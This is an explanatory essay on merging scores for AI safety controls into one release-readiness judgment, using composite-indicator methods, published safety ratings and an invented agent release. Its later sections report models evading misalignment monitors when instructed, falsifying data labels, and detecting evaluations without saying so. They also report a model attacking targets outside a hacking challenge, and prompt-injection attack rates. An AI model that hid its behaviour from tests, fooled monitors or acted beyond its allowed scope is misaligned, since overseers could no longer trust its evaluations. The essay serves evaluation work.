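# How to combine many AI safety controls into one readiness judgment

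## What a readiness judgment is and what goes into it

A readiness judgment is a verdict on whether an AI system may be deployed in a particular way with the controls it has. The evidence usually comes from several teams. One measures how often a filter lets a dangerous request through, while another checks who can copy the model's files. Their findings come in different units and may conflict, and somebody has to combine them into one answer about whether the system is ready.

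A safety control is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) identified 831 separate measures in 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risks. It sorted them into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability. The largest group, operational process, has 295 measures and includes testing, auditing and monitoring after release.

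The same researchers noticed that many of the measures came with no statement of the risk they were meant to address. This is a serious omission for a readiness judgment, because a control helps only against the harms it can block. A classifier that catches requests for malware does not stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model elsewhere. A threat pathway is a sequence of events that could lead to a specific harm, together with the controls that could interrupt it.

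### Who makes the judgment, and why they want one answer

Developers make the readiness judgment first. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The evaluator METR compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models and eleven cover the security of the model weights, but only nine contain conditions for halting a deployment. Of the other three, Magic's and NVIDIA's contain conditions for halting a model's development instead, and Cohere's contains neither.

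The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires a developer that signs to decide whether each severe risk it has identified, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin and may proceed only if all of these risks are acceptable. It must then give the EU's AI Office its detailed reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would stop holding. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer can add controls or restrict access and then assess them again, so the judgment always concerns a particular way of deploying the system.

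Outside raters also combine assessments, mostly from public documents. For example, the non-profits SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute publish scores for companies. Regulators mainly check the developer's existing judgment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and have them recalled apply from 2 August 2026.

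Britain has weaker powers. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but it depends on developers to provide them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) relayed a newspaper report that the US government had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the Institute and had since dropped the request. A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) listed ten gaps in the rules on AI, including the definition of acceptable risks, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop.

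The most obvious reason these people would want one answer instead of a file of separate findings is that releasing a system is a single act, and whoever authorises it cannot authorise the filter and refuse the weight security. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports that technical teams score an agent's behaviour and governance teams keep checklists of controls, but the person who owns the deployment has nothing that connects the two. Bousetouane works for a company that builds such a connecting score and so has an interest in the claim, but the description is plausible. The proposed index also includes hard requirements that a system must meet whatever its other scores are, because averaging everything into a single number can hide a defect that ought to block release.

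### Ranking, tracking and deciding

A combined score can be used to rank organisations, track progress over time, or decide on a release. These uses need different methods, and a score built for one does not transfer to another.

A ranking only needs to get the order right. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. In July 2026, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral came last with 0.33. If the graders were too generous to all nine by the same amount, the order would not change. But the order does depend on what the rater looks at. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI and put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The Future of Life Institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, at 2.01 against 1.32. Stelling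 and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because they score only the commitments written into a framework, while other raters also count things like published safety research.

A judgment used for tracking mainly needs to be made the same way each time. The Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two. SaferAI now keeps its method fixed for the same reason, but after its first round, in 2024, it switched from scoring all public documents to scoring only the frameworks. A company's score could have changed between those rounds even if the company did nothing differently.

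A release decision measures one system against an absolute standard, so an error shared by all scores becomes dangerous, even though it would not change a ranking. If every score is ten points too high, the ranking stays the same, but a system that deserves 65 clears a pass mark of 70. Even the best of nine may not be good enough to release. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform. Evidence can also be missing. The Institute cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. A ranking can omit that item for every company, but a developer deciding on a release has to consider it if theft of the model could lead to harm.

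*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the same distinction for software that reads financial documents. It proves that under any weighted average, one system can score higher than another while doing worse on the most important dimension. A score may therefore rank systems that have already met the safety constraints, but it should not decide whether they meet them. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to finance, so it applies equally to safety controls.

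Unlike the other two uses, a release decision needs a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the decision-maker will accept, stated before the assessment. All twelve developers in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining one. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer without a stated tolerance still has one in effect, since its choice of safeguards implies some level of acceptable risk. However, outsiders have a hard time seeing what that level is.

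### What the makers of composite indicators already know

Economists and statisticians have been merging unlike measurements into single numbers for decades. They call the result a composite indicator: one number built from several separate indicators by scaling, weighting and combining them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its running example is a United Nations index of countries' technological achievement, which merges eight indicators as different as patents per head, telephones and years of schooling. The handbook sets out ten steps:

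1. Build a theoretical framework that defines what the number should measure and what its parts are.
2. Select the data.
3. Deal with missing data, for instance by estimating the gaps.
4. Study how the indicators relate to one another, a step known as multivariate analysis.
5. Normalise, which means putting scores measured in different units on a common scale.
6. Weight and aggregate. This includes settling compensability, the degree to which a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another.
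7. Run a sensitivity analysis, a test of how far the result changes when scores, weights or rules change.
8. Go back to the data to see which indicators drive the result.
9. Compare the result with other indicators.
10. Present the results clearly.

Most of this applies to safety controls, but with some care, because the handbook is about indicators that compare and rank countries. Step 4 is hard to apply because the handbook advises against multivariate analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and a single release is a sample of one. Without data on many similar releases, evaluators have to test two controls together to learn whether they tend to fail together.

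The handbook describes a long-standing disagreement over whether to combine indicators. "Aggregators" think a single summary figure captures something real and attracts attention. "Non-aggregators" would stop at a well-chosen set of indicators because they regard the weights as arbitrary. Their objection is valid, and it is stronger in AI safety than in economics. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but it weights them by relative prices, and there are no market prices for comparing a misuse classifier with security for model weights. The handbook also warns that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent.

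If a report only lists a score for each control, whoever decides on release must still weigh the controls, and nobody else can check the weights. It is better to combine the scores openly and report the separate scores alongside the result.

### The forms such judgments take in AI safety

In SaferAI's checklist, Stelling and colleagues mark each company's framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention at all) to 100%. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. The totals run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, and readers can easily trace a low total to the items behind it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria measure whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could therefore earn points for setting a danger threshold that is far too high.

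A tier is a named level that a system or company reaches only when it meets every requirement listed for that level, so exceeding one requirement doesn't make up for missing another. Several developers' frameworks work this way. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced, a model that crossed a capability threshold could go ahead only with the safeguards required at that threshold.

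The Future of Life Institute's index is a report card. Seven experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the domains they know, from risk assessment to information sharing. The Institute averages the grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. It sets no weights for the 37 indicators within the domains, so each expert decides which matter most. This makes good use of their expertise but makes the grades somewhat less consistent. Other report cards cover single models. The tool in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) turns a model's test results into one graded score, which depends on whether the tool uses average or worst-case answers.

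The fourth form, the safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It does not have to contain a total.

### An invented release

An example with fixed numbers lets readers compare methods on the same material. The company, the product and all the figures are invented.

The company wants to release a tool-using agent, an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by running software, changing files and sending messages. The company's assessors have given each of eight controls a score out of 100, and company policy sets a pass mark of 70.

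| No. | Control | How it works | Guards against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Misuse | 90 |
| 2 | Misuse classifier | A separate model screens requests and answers | Misuse | 90 |
| 3 | Account monitoring | Staff and software look for suspicious patterns of use | Misuse | 80 |
| 4 | Action filter | Software blocks forbidden types of action | Damaging actions by the agent | 80 |
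| 5 | AI action reviewer | A second model checks each action before it runs | Damaging actions by the agent | 90 |
| 6 | Stop-and-rollback procedure | Operators halt the agent and undo its changes | Damaging actions by the agent | 80 |
| 7 | Model-weight security | Access limits and other defences protect the weights | Theft of the model | 20 |
| 8 | Incident response | A team contains the damage and informs those affected | Limits harm afterwards | 80 |

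There are three threat pathways. Controls 1 to 3 protect against misuse, controls 4 to 6 protect against damaging actions that the agent takes itself, and control 7 is the only one that protects against theft. Control 8 is used after something has gone wrong and doesn't prevent any of the three.

The example also needs a link between scores and failures. A control's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. For this example only, the miss rate in percent is 100 minus the score, so a control that scores 90 misses 10% of harmful cases. Real scores can rarely be converted this way. A 90% from SaferAI, for instance, means that a framework document covers a criterion in excellent detail, and it doesn't measure how often any control fails.

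Before the assessment, the company set its risk tolerance. It will accept the success of 0.5% of misuse attempts, 0.5% of the agent's attempts at damaging actions, and 5% of attempts to steal the model. Each limit applies to the joint miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases that every control on the pathway fails to stop. This rate depends on more than the controls' separate miss rates, because several controls can fail at once for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, wording that gets past the model's trained refusals might also get past the misuse classifier.

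The plain average of the eight scores is 76.25, well above the pass mark. A weakest-link rule, which sets the overall score to the lowest individual score, gives 20.

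## Choosing and scoring the individual controls

The average of 76.25 and the weakest-link result of 20 both depend on the eight individual scores. Before scoring anything, assessors have to decide what a score describes: a company, a policy document, a model, or one deployment of a model. A release decision needs scores for the deployment, but the Future of Life Institute grades companies and SaferAI grades documents. A system card, the developer's published report on tests of a new model, mostly describes the model.

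A control's score applies only to the model it was measured with, so assessors should measure it again when the model changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, where a careless agent could leak data or buy something without permission. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused such an outcome in 18.8% of the tests when it ran alone and in 8.0% when it had written instructions on when to ask the user for approval. Deployed agents get these instructions by default, but a customer who removed them would lose their benefit. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the two rates were 3.4% and 3.0%, so the same control added much less.

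The assessors must also choose the unit for the miss rate, because a rate per attempt is little help in judging a control against an attacker who can try fifteen times. They need to define a catch as well, because the results change if escalation to a human counts as a catch.

### Gaps and double counting

Statisticians distinguish two ways indicators can relate to what they measure. The definitions here follow *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026). In reflective measurement, one hidden quantity causes all the indicators, as a room's temperature affects the reading on every thermometer in it. Each indicator x_i equals λ_i η + ε_i, where η is the hidden quantity, λ_i is how strongly the indicator responds to it and ε_i is error. Removing one thermometer loses some precision, but the others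 still measure the temperature.

In formative measurement, the indicators make up the thing measured, so leaving one out changes what is being measured. The formula expresses the thing measured, η, in terms of the indicators, x_i: η = Σ γ_i x_i + ζ, where γ_i is the contribution of each indicator and ζ is an error term.

A list of safety controls is formative, meaning that each control contributes a different part of overall safety rather than measuring the same underlying level. A company can easily be good at training refusals and bad at securing model weights. If the assessors of the invented release left out weight security, the average would rise from 76.25 to 84.3, but it would no longer account for theft of the weights.

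Using statistics to shorten the list of controls can remove ones that matter. The OECD handbook includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of indicators describes one dimension. A low alpha is a warning sign for a set of thermometers, which should agree because they all measure the same temperature. It means very little for controls, which can protect against different things, and an assessor who deleted the controls whose scores don't vary with the rest might well delete the only protection against theft. The tests within a single control, though, are often reflective, meaning that their results depend on the same underlying property. For example, a thousand harmful requests drawn from the same pool all test the same ability to refuse, so dropping a hundred of them at random does little harm.

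The list should start from the threat pathways rather than the data teams already have, because every omission changes the meaning of the total. Even careful teams can overlook common failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two hospital teams that used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a group lists the ways a process could fail and rates each one. The teams examined how their hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics. The study then compared their lists with 22 incidents from the hospitals' own records. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. For an AI release, the obvious precaution is to check the list of pathways against incidents from earlier releases before scoring anything.

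The opposite mistake is to count one thing twice. Suppose the assessors split the misuse classifier into a screen for requests and a screen for answers and gave each a 90. The average would rise from 76.25 to 77.8 with no change to the system. The Future of Life Institute published a table of criteria for five companies that includes an example of double counting. Three equally weighted items ask whether a company has defined its risk tolerance at least in words, partly in numbers, and fully in numbers, so a company that sets a full numerical tolerance satisfies all three. This is defensible as a way to reward precision, but the three items measure one achievement and should count as one item in the total.

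Correlation alone is not enough to tell whether two items overlap. In the OECD's example of an e-business index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two might be duplicates or might measure different stages of adoption. For controls, the useful question is whether each could stop a harmful case that the other lets through.

### Four levels of evidence

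Two controls with the same score can be supported by very different evidence. Four levels of evidence cover most cases and are shown here for the invented release's stop-and-rollback procedure.

| Level | What the assessor has seen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A policy or plan describes the control | The manual tells operators how to halt the agent and undo its changes |
| In place | The control exists in the system under review | The release version has a halt command and backups |
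| Operating | Records show the control running in normal use | Logs show daily backups and regular use of the halt command |
| Shown to work | Tests measure how many harmful cases it stops | Operators reverse 80 of 100 staged damaging actions |

Only the last level supports an estimate of a control's miss rate. It is easy to overlook the gap between the third level and the fourth. OpenAI runs software that looks for misaligned behaviour whenever GPT-6 Astra is used with tools, so the monitoring operates about as widely as it could. In the company's own tests, however, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to. Assessors should write the level next to each score, since a 90 could otherwise mean either a well-written plan or a tested control.

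SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks deliberately stays at the first level. It scores each framework on 65 criteria, giving 780 separate scores, and each criterion has a checklist. To score well on risk tolerance, for instance, a framework must clearly state one for each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. Stelling and colleagues give 0% if a framework does not mention a criterion, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for excellent treatment and 100% for the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Some criteria can be met by either of two routes, and the scorers count the better one, so a developer that has outsiders run rigorous evaluations does not lose points for lacking its own.

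One researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency between companies, and the group kept revising until few disagreements remained. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, over 100,000 words in all. This record is much better than most ratings have, and it lets a company dispute a particular score. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, so readers can watch for a conflict of interest. Consensus scores don't show how far apart the scorers were at the start. Assessors of a release should have two people score each control separately and keep both scores, because a large gap usually means that the criterion is vague.

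Stelling and colleagues score only written commitments, so their scores will be too low for a company with strong but undocumented safeguards and too high for one that makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. For example, they note that xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, which is a published summary of a model's properties and test results. A framework also earns credit for promising an outside audit even if the company then picks an auditor with little expertise or independence.

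Restricting the assessment to frameworks makes sense for comparing companies, because large companies publish far more than small ones, model cards vary in depth, and a research paper may describe something the company did once and then dropped. Somebody deciding on a release should look beyond the framework to the logs and the tests.

### Scores that only give an order

SaferAI's percentages are labels for seven ordered levels, so they form an ordinal scale. A score of 50 is better than 25, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 25 to 50 is not necessarily worth as much as the step from 50 to 75. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, which makes multiples meaningful. Miss rate is on a ratio scale, since a control that misses 20% of harmful cases lets through twice as many as one that misses 10%.

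Averages of ordinal scores depend on how far apart the levels' numbers are. SaferAI placed its seven levels closer together at both ends of the scale because distinguishing no effort from almost none takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. This spacing was chosen for grading and doesn't measure how much safety each step adds. The following invented example keeps the levels in the same order but renumbers them from 0 to 6.

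| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average with SaferAI's labels | Average with labels 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 75 | 75 | 0 | 50 | 2.67 |
| Framework B | 100 | 25 | 10 | 45 | 3.00 |

A ranks higher with the first set of labels and B with the second, although no assessor has changed their mind. Renumbering can reverse the order unless one framework does at least as well as the other on every criterion. Small gaps, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, deserve particular suspicion.

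Strictly speaking, the same problem applies to averaging several people's scores for one item. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a study of quality checks in radiotherapy, lists among the weaknesses of its own method that means across raters are not justified on such scales. Taking the median, or having the raters agree on a level, avoids the problem. People will keep averaging ordinal scores because they often have nothing else. The averages are tolerable for tracking progress, but a pass mark of 70 is arbitrary because the spacing of the scale is.

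### Risk matrices and multiplied scores

Engineers have long argued about this because two of their most popular tools depend on ordinal ratings. The first is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority such as "high" or "medium" to each combination of frequency and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random. This matters for AI safety because the harms that worry people most are often thought to be rare and very severe.

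The second tool is the risk priority number used in FMEA. A team rates the severity of a failure, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings. The result runs from 1 to 1,000, but Shebl and colleagues report that only 120 of those values can occur. Scores of 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 different combinations. A failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does one with ratings of 2, 3 and 10, even though the first may kill somebody and the second is a nuisance that is hard to spot. The same small change can also affect equal scores differently. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, but adding one point of severity raises the first score to 256 and the second only to 216.

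Including detection in the score causes a separate problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that an easily detected failure gets a much lower number even though the hazard is no smaller. The same can happen with AI controls if a team lets good monitoring lower its rating of how much damage an agent could do.

Multiplying frequency and severity ratings goes wrong even when the ratings have a definite meaning. Suppose each step on either scale stands for a factor of ten. A hazard rated 1 for frequency and 4 for severity has the same product as a hazard rated 2 for both, but its risk is ten times as large. The ratings should be added instead, because they are logarithms. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) uses more realistic values, from the kind of table found in industrial standards, and shows that risks with the same product can differ by a factor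 of almost a thousand.

The car industry eventually gave up the multiplied score. In the 2008 edition of its manual, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American trade body, already suggested that companies should not use the number as their primary means of assessing risk (AIAG, 2008, list of changes). In June 2019 it published a joint handbook with the VDA, the German car industry association, and announced that "Action Priority" tables would replace the number (AIAG, 2019). VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) confirms the replacement. A team now looks up its combination of severity, occurrence and detection in a table to see how urgently it should act.

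The advantage of a lookup table is that somebody has considered each combination and can be asked to defend it. Cox's objections still apply, though, because a risk matrix is itself a lookup table, with the same coarse categories and subjective ratings. For safety controls, it is better to measure a miss rate wherever a test is possible and to reserve ordinal levels for controls such as incident response plans, which often can't be tested. Where only levels are available, the assessors should state in words what each level requires and avoid multiplying the levels.

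### Putting the measurements on one scale

Controls that do have measurements still come in different units, such as percentages of blocked requests and minutes to halt an agent. The common way of normalising them is min-max scaling, which subtracts the lowest value in the group from each value and divides by the range:

score = 100 × (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

For a quantity where less is better, such as a miss rate, one subtracts the result from 100. The formula makes each score depend on the rest of the group. The misuse classifier in the invented release misses 10% of harmful cases. If competitors' classifiers missed between 8% and 12%, it would score 50. If another company then released a classifier that missed 40%, the first classifier's score would jump to 94 even though it had not improved. This makes the score useless for a decision about one release, though it may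 be acceptable in a ranking.

Fixed goalposts solve this by setting the values that count as 0 and 100 in advance. If missing 100% scores 0 and missing 0% scores 100, the classifier scores 90 regardless of how others perform. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues add that fixed goalposts keep scores comparable over time. A decision-maker can place a goalpost at the risk tolerance, so that the score shows how far the system is from an acceptable level, but should not move the goalposts after the results are in.

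Even with good goalposts, large differences near the top of a scale can look small. On OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a gain of less than four points on a scale from 0 to 100, but the miss rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, so each attack was about one-eighteenth as likely to succeed. The miss rate is therefore more informative than the success rate for comparing nearly perfect controls.

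"Saturation" has two meanings that call for different responses. In index construction, it means that further gains add little beyond a sufficient level, and assessors can account for this by capping the score at that level. The cap still works after scores are averaged, but a minimum requirement does not, because a high score on another control can hide a failure to meet it.

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes it. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. Passing a saturated test shows that a control can handle the attacks in that test, which may be old. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This doesn't refute the 99.79% result, because the two sets of tests differ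 in both the attacks and the number of attempts. But an assessor who had seen only that result would probably have been too optimistic about how well Astra resists a persistent attacker.

### When evidence is missing

Assessors can treat a missing score as zero, fill in an estimate, or carry a range of possible scores through the calculation. Their choice can determine the readiness judgment. Suppose nobody has tested the invented release's stop-and-rollback procedure, so its score of 80 is unavailable, and the other seven scores are unchanged.

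| Treatment | Score used | Average of all eight | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 66.25 | Fails |
| Estimate from the mean of the other seven | 75.7 | 75.7 | Passes |
| Full range | 0 to 100 | 66.25 to 78.75 | Undecided |
| Narrower range, if there is partial evidence | 40 to 90 | 71.25 to 77.5 | Passes |

SaferAI scores a commitment as zero if a company's public documents don't contain it. This is reasonable for SaferAI's purpose, which is to check what those documents contain, and it gives companies a reason to disclose more. In a release decision, however, scoring missing evidence as zero would give an untested control the same score as one that doesn't work, even though the untested control needs a test and the broken one needs a repair.

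Estimates are riskier because the standard methods for filling gaps assume that the missing values do not differ systematically from the known ones, once other available data are taken into account. The OECD notes that this assumption fails when, for example, rich households are less likely to report their income, and that no statistical test can detect such a pattern. In AI safety, a team similarly has more reason to postpone or withhold a test that it expects to go badly. Filling the gap with the mean of the other controls is especially hard to justify, since a formative list gives no reason to think that the controls resemble each other. It also gives the same result as leaving the missing control out, since 75.7 is the average of the seven known scores.

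A range is the best default for a release because it shows whether the missing test result could change the verdict. If the verdict is the same at both ends of the range, the company can postpone the test as far as the average is concerned. If the verdict changes, as it does with the full range above, the company should run the test or give the control the lowest credible score.

### When the model recognises the test

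A test of trained refusals is evidence about deployment only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that looks for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%.

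Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, given so much awareness and only three days of testing. In one test, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

To check how much the problem mattered in a different setting, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 53% fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. After it removed the tasks in which either model voiced awareness of a test, the reduction was about 57%, so voiced awareness does not explain the improvement on those tasks. The check cannot remove unvoiced awareness, which may account for most cases. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations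 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signals of evaluation awareness to see what changes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model then cooperated more with misuse, but its misalignment rates stayed below those of two earlier models tested without suppression. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar rise in misaligned behaviour but cautions that questions about causality remain open.

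A test can also exaggerate the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. The model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. The Institute could not yet tell how much this belief influenced the model's actions.

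Assessors should therefore report results separately for tests with and without signs of awareness. Suppose the 10% miss rate for trained refusals in the invented release came from 1,000 harmful requests, and the model showed signs of awareness on half of them. If it failed on 10 of those and 90 of the other 500, the miss rate on requests without signs of awareness would be 18%, and the score would be 82 instead of 90. Even 82 may be too high, because the model may have recognised some of the other 500 as tests without showing it.

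Access limits on the model's weights work the same way whatever the model believes. The action filter is ordinary software too, but a well-behaved agent may attempt so few forbidden actions during a test that the filter has almost nothing to block, so testers should send forbidden actions directly to the filter.

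## Setting the weights

Once each control has a score, the assessors must decide how much each score counts. The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average. If x_i is the score of control i and w_i is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the total is:

S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Suppose control i loses one point, so the total falls by w_i. To restore the total, control j has to gain Δx_j points, where w_j Δx_j = w_i. This gives:

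Δx_j = w_i / w_j

The ratio of two weights is the number of points one control must gain to offset a one-point loss on the other.

In the invented release, all eight controls have a weight of 1/8, so a point gained on one control offsets a point lost on any other. Suppose the assessors decide that model-weight security (control 7) matters three times as much as any other control. Its weight becomes 0.3, the other seven get 0.1 each, and the total drops from 76.25 to 65, below the pass mark. But the company can still offset each point it lacks on security by gaining three points on other controls. If it raised the other seven controls to 100, the release would score 76 with its poor protection against theft unchanged, and exactly 70 with no protection at all.

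The exchange rate also depends on the goalposts. Each percentage point of the misuse classifier's miss rate is currently worth one point. If the assessors gave a score of zero to a miss rate of 20% instead of 100%, each percentage point would be worth five points, so the same change in the miss rate would count five times as much at the same weight. Assessors should therefore settle the goalposts before they discuss weights.

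People usually set weights by how important they think each control is. The OECD handbook calls this inconsistent, because the weights in an average work as trade-offs between scores, whatever people meant by them. Trained refusals may be among the most important controls a company has, yet raising their score from 90 to 91 may be worth very little. An expert asked how important refusals are will probably think of the whole control, but the formula applies the answer to each point of the score.

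### Why equal weights can have unequal influence

An indicator's weight is also a poor guide to how much that indicator affects which companies or systems rank highest. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures this influence as the share of the variation in total scores that would disappear, on average, if every company or system had the same score on that indicator. If the relationship between the indicator and the total is linear, this share equals their squared correlation.

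Their example is a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of 1/3 for each. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The influence of each indicator is then w_i² σ_i² / Σ w_j² σ_j², where σ_i² is its variance. Publications get 7/9 and the other two get 1/9 each. (The paper prints 1/63 for these two, but its own formula gives 1/9, and the three shares have to add up to 1.)

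Giving the three indicators the same variance only partly solves the problem, because correlations between them also affect their influence. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and not at all with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for both teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. By this measure, teaching has (1 + 0.7)², or 2.89, times the influence of publications, although the dean weighted them equally.

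In published indices, too, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the total. The 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index gave life expectancy and income a weight of 1/3 each, literacy 2/9 and school enrolment 1/9. Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had about the same influence, between 0.78 and 0.84, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others. In an index of sustainability, two groups of indicators each had a weight of 2/7. Holding one group fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the totals, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth.

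Changing the weights often cannot fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the stated importance, and in four of the five indices they tried, some of those weights were negative.

Influence in this sense applies only when comparing several systems. For a single release, a weight only sets how much a gain on one control offsets a loss on another. But influence matters to a developer that applies one formula to every release. If model-weight security scores 20 each time, it lowers every total by the same amount and doesn't affect which release looks safest, however high its weight.

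### Hidden weights in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally but leaves the weights within each domain to its seven reviewers. The table gives the grades from the Summer 2026 edition and the number of indicators in each domain.

| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
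|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
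| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| *Number of indicators* | 37 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| *Even weight of each indicator* | | 1/36 | 1/54 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/60 |

The scores are more reliable than the letter grades. The Institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables and C+ in its text, with the same score of 2.28 in both. The domain grades also seem to be rounded down, since Anthropic's six average only 2.55.

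The last row of the table shows each indicator's share of the total if the reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally. Each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up 1/60 of the total, and each of the four existential-safety indicators 1/24, or two and a half times as much. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so whistleblowing would make up an eighth of the total. Tests for dangerous capabilities would make up 1/36, less than the combined 1/30 for two information-sharing indicators, which are whether a company filled in the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence.

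Probably nobody chose these proportions. They follow from how many indicators the Institute put in each domain, and they shift when it adds one. This edition has two new indicators under current harms, on safety incidents and military use. Under even weighting, they would cut the weight of each of the other seven from 1/42 to 1/54.

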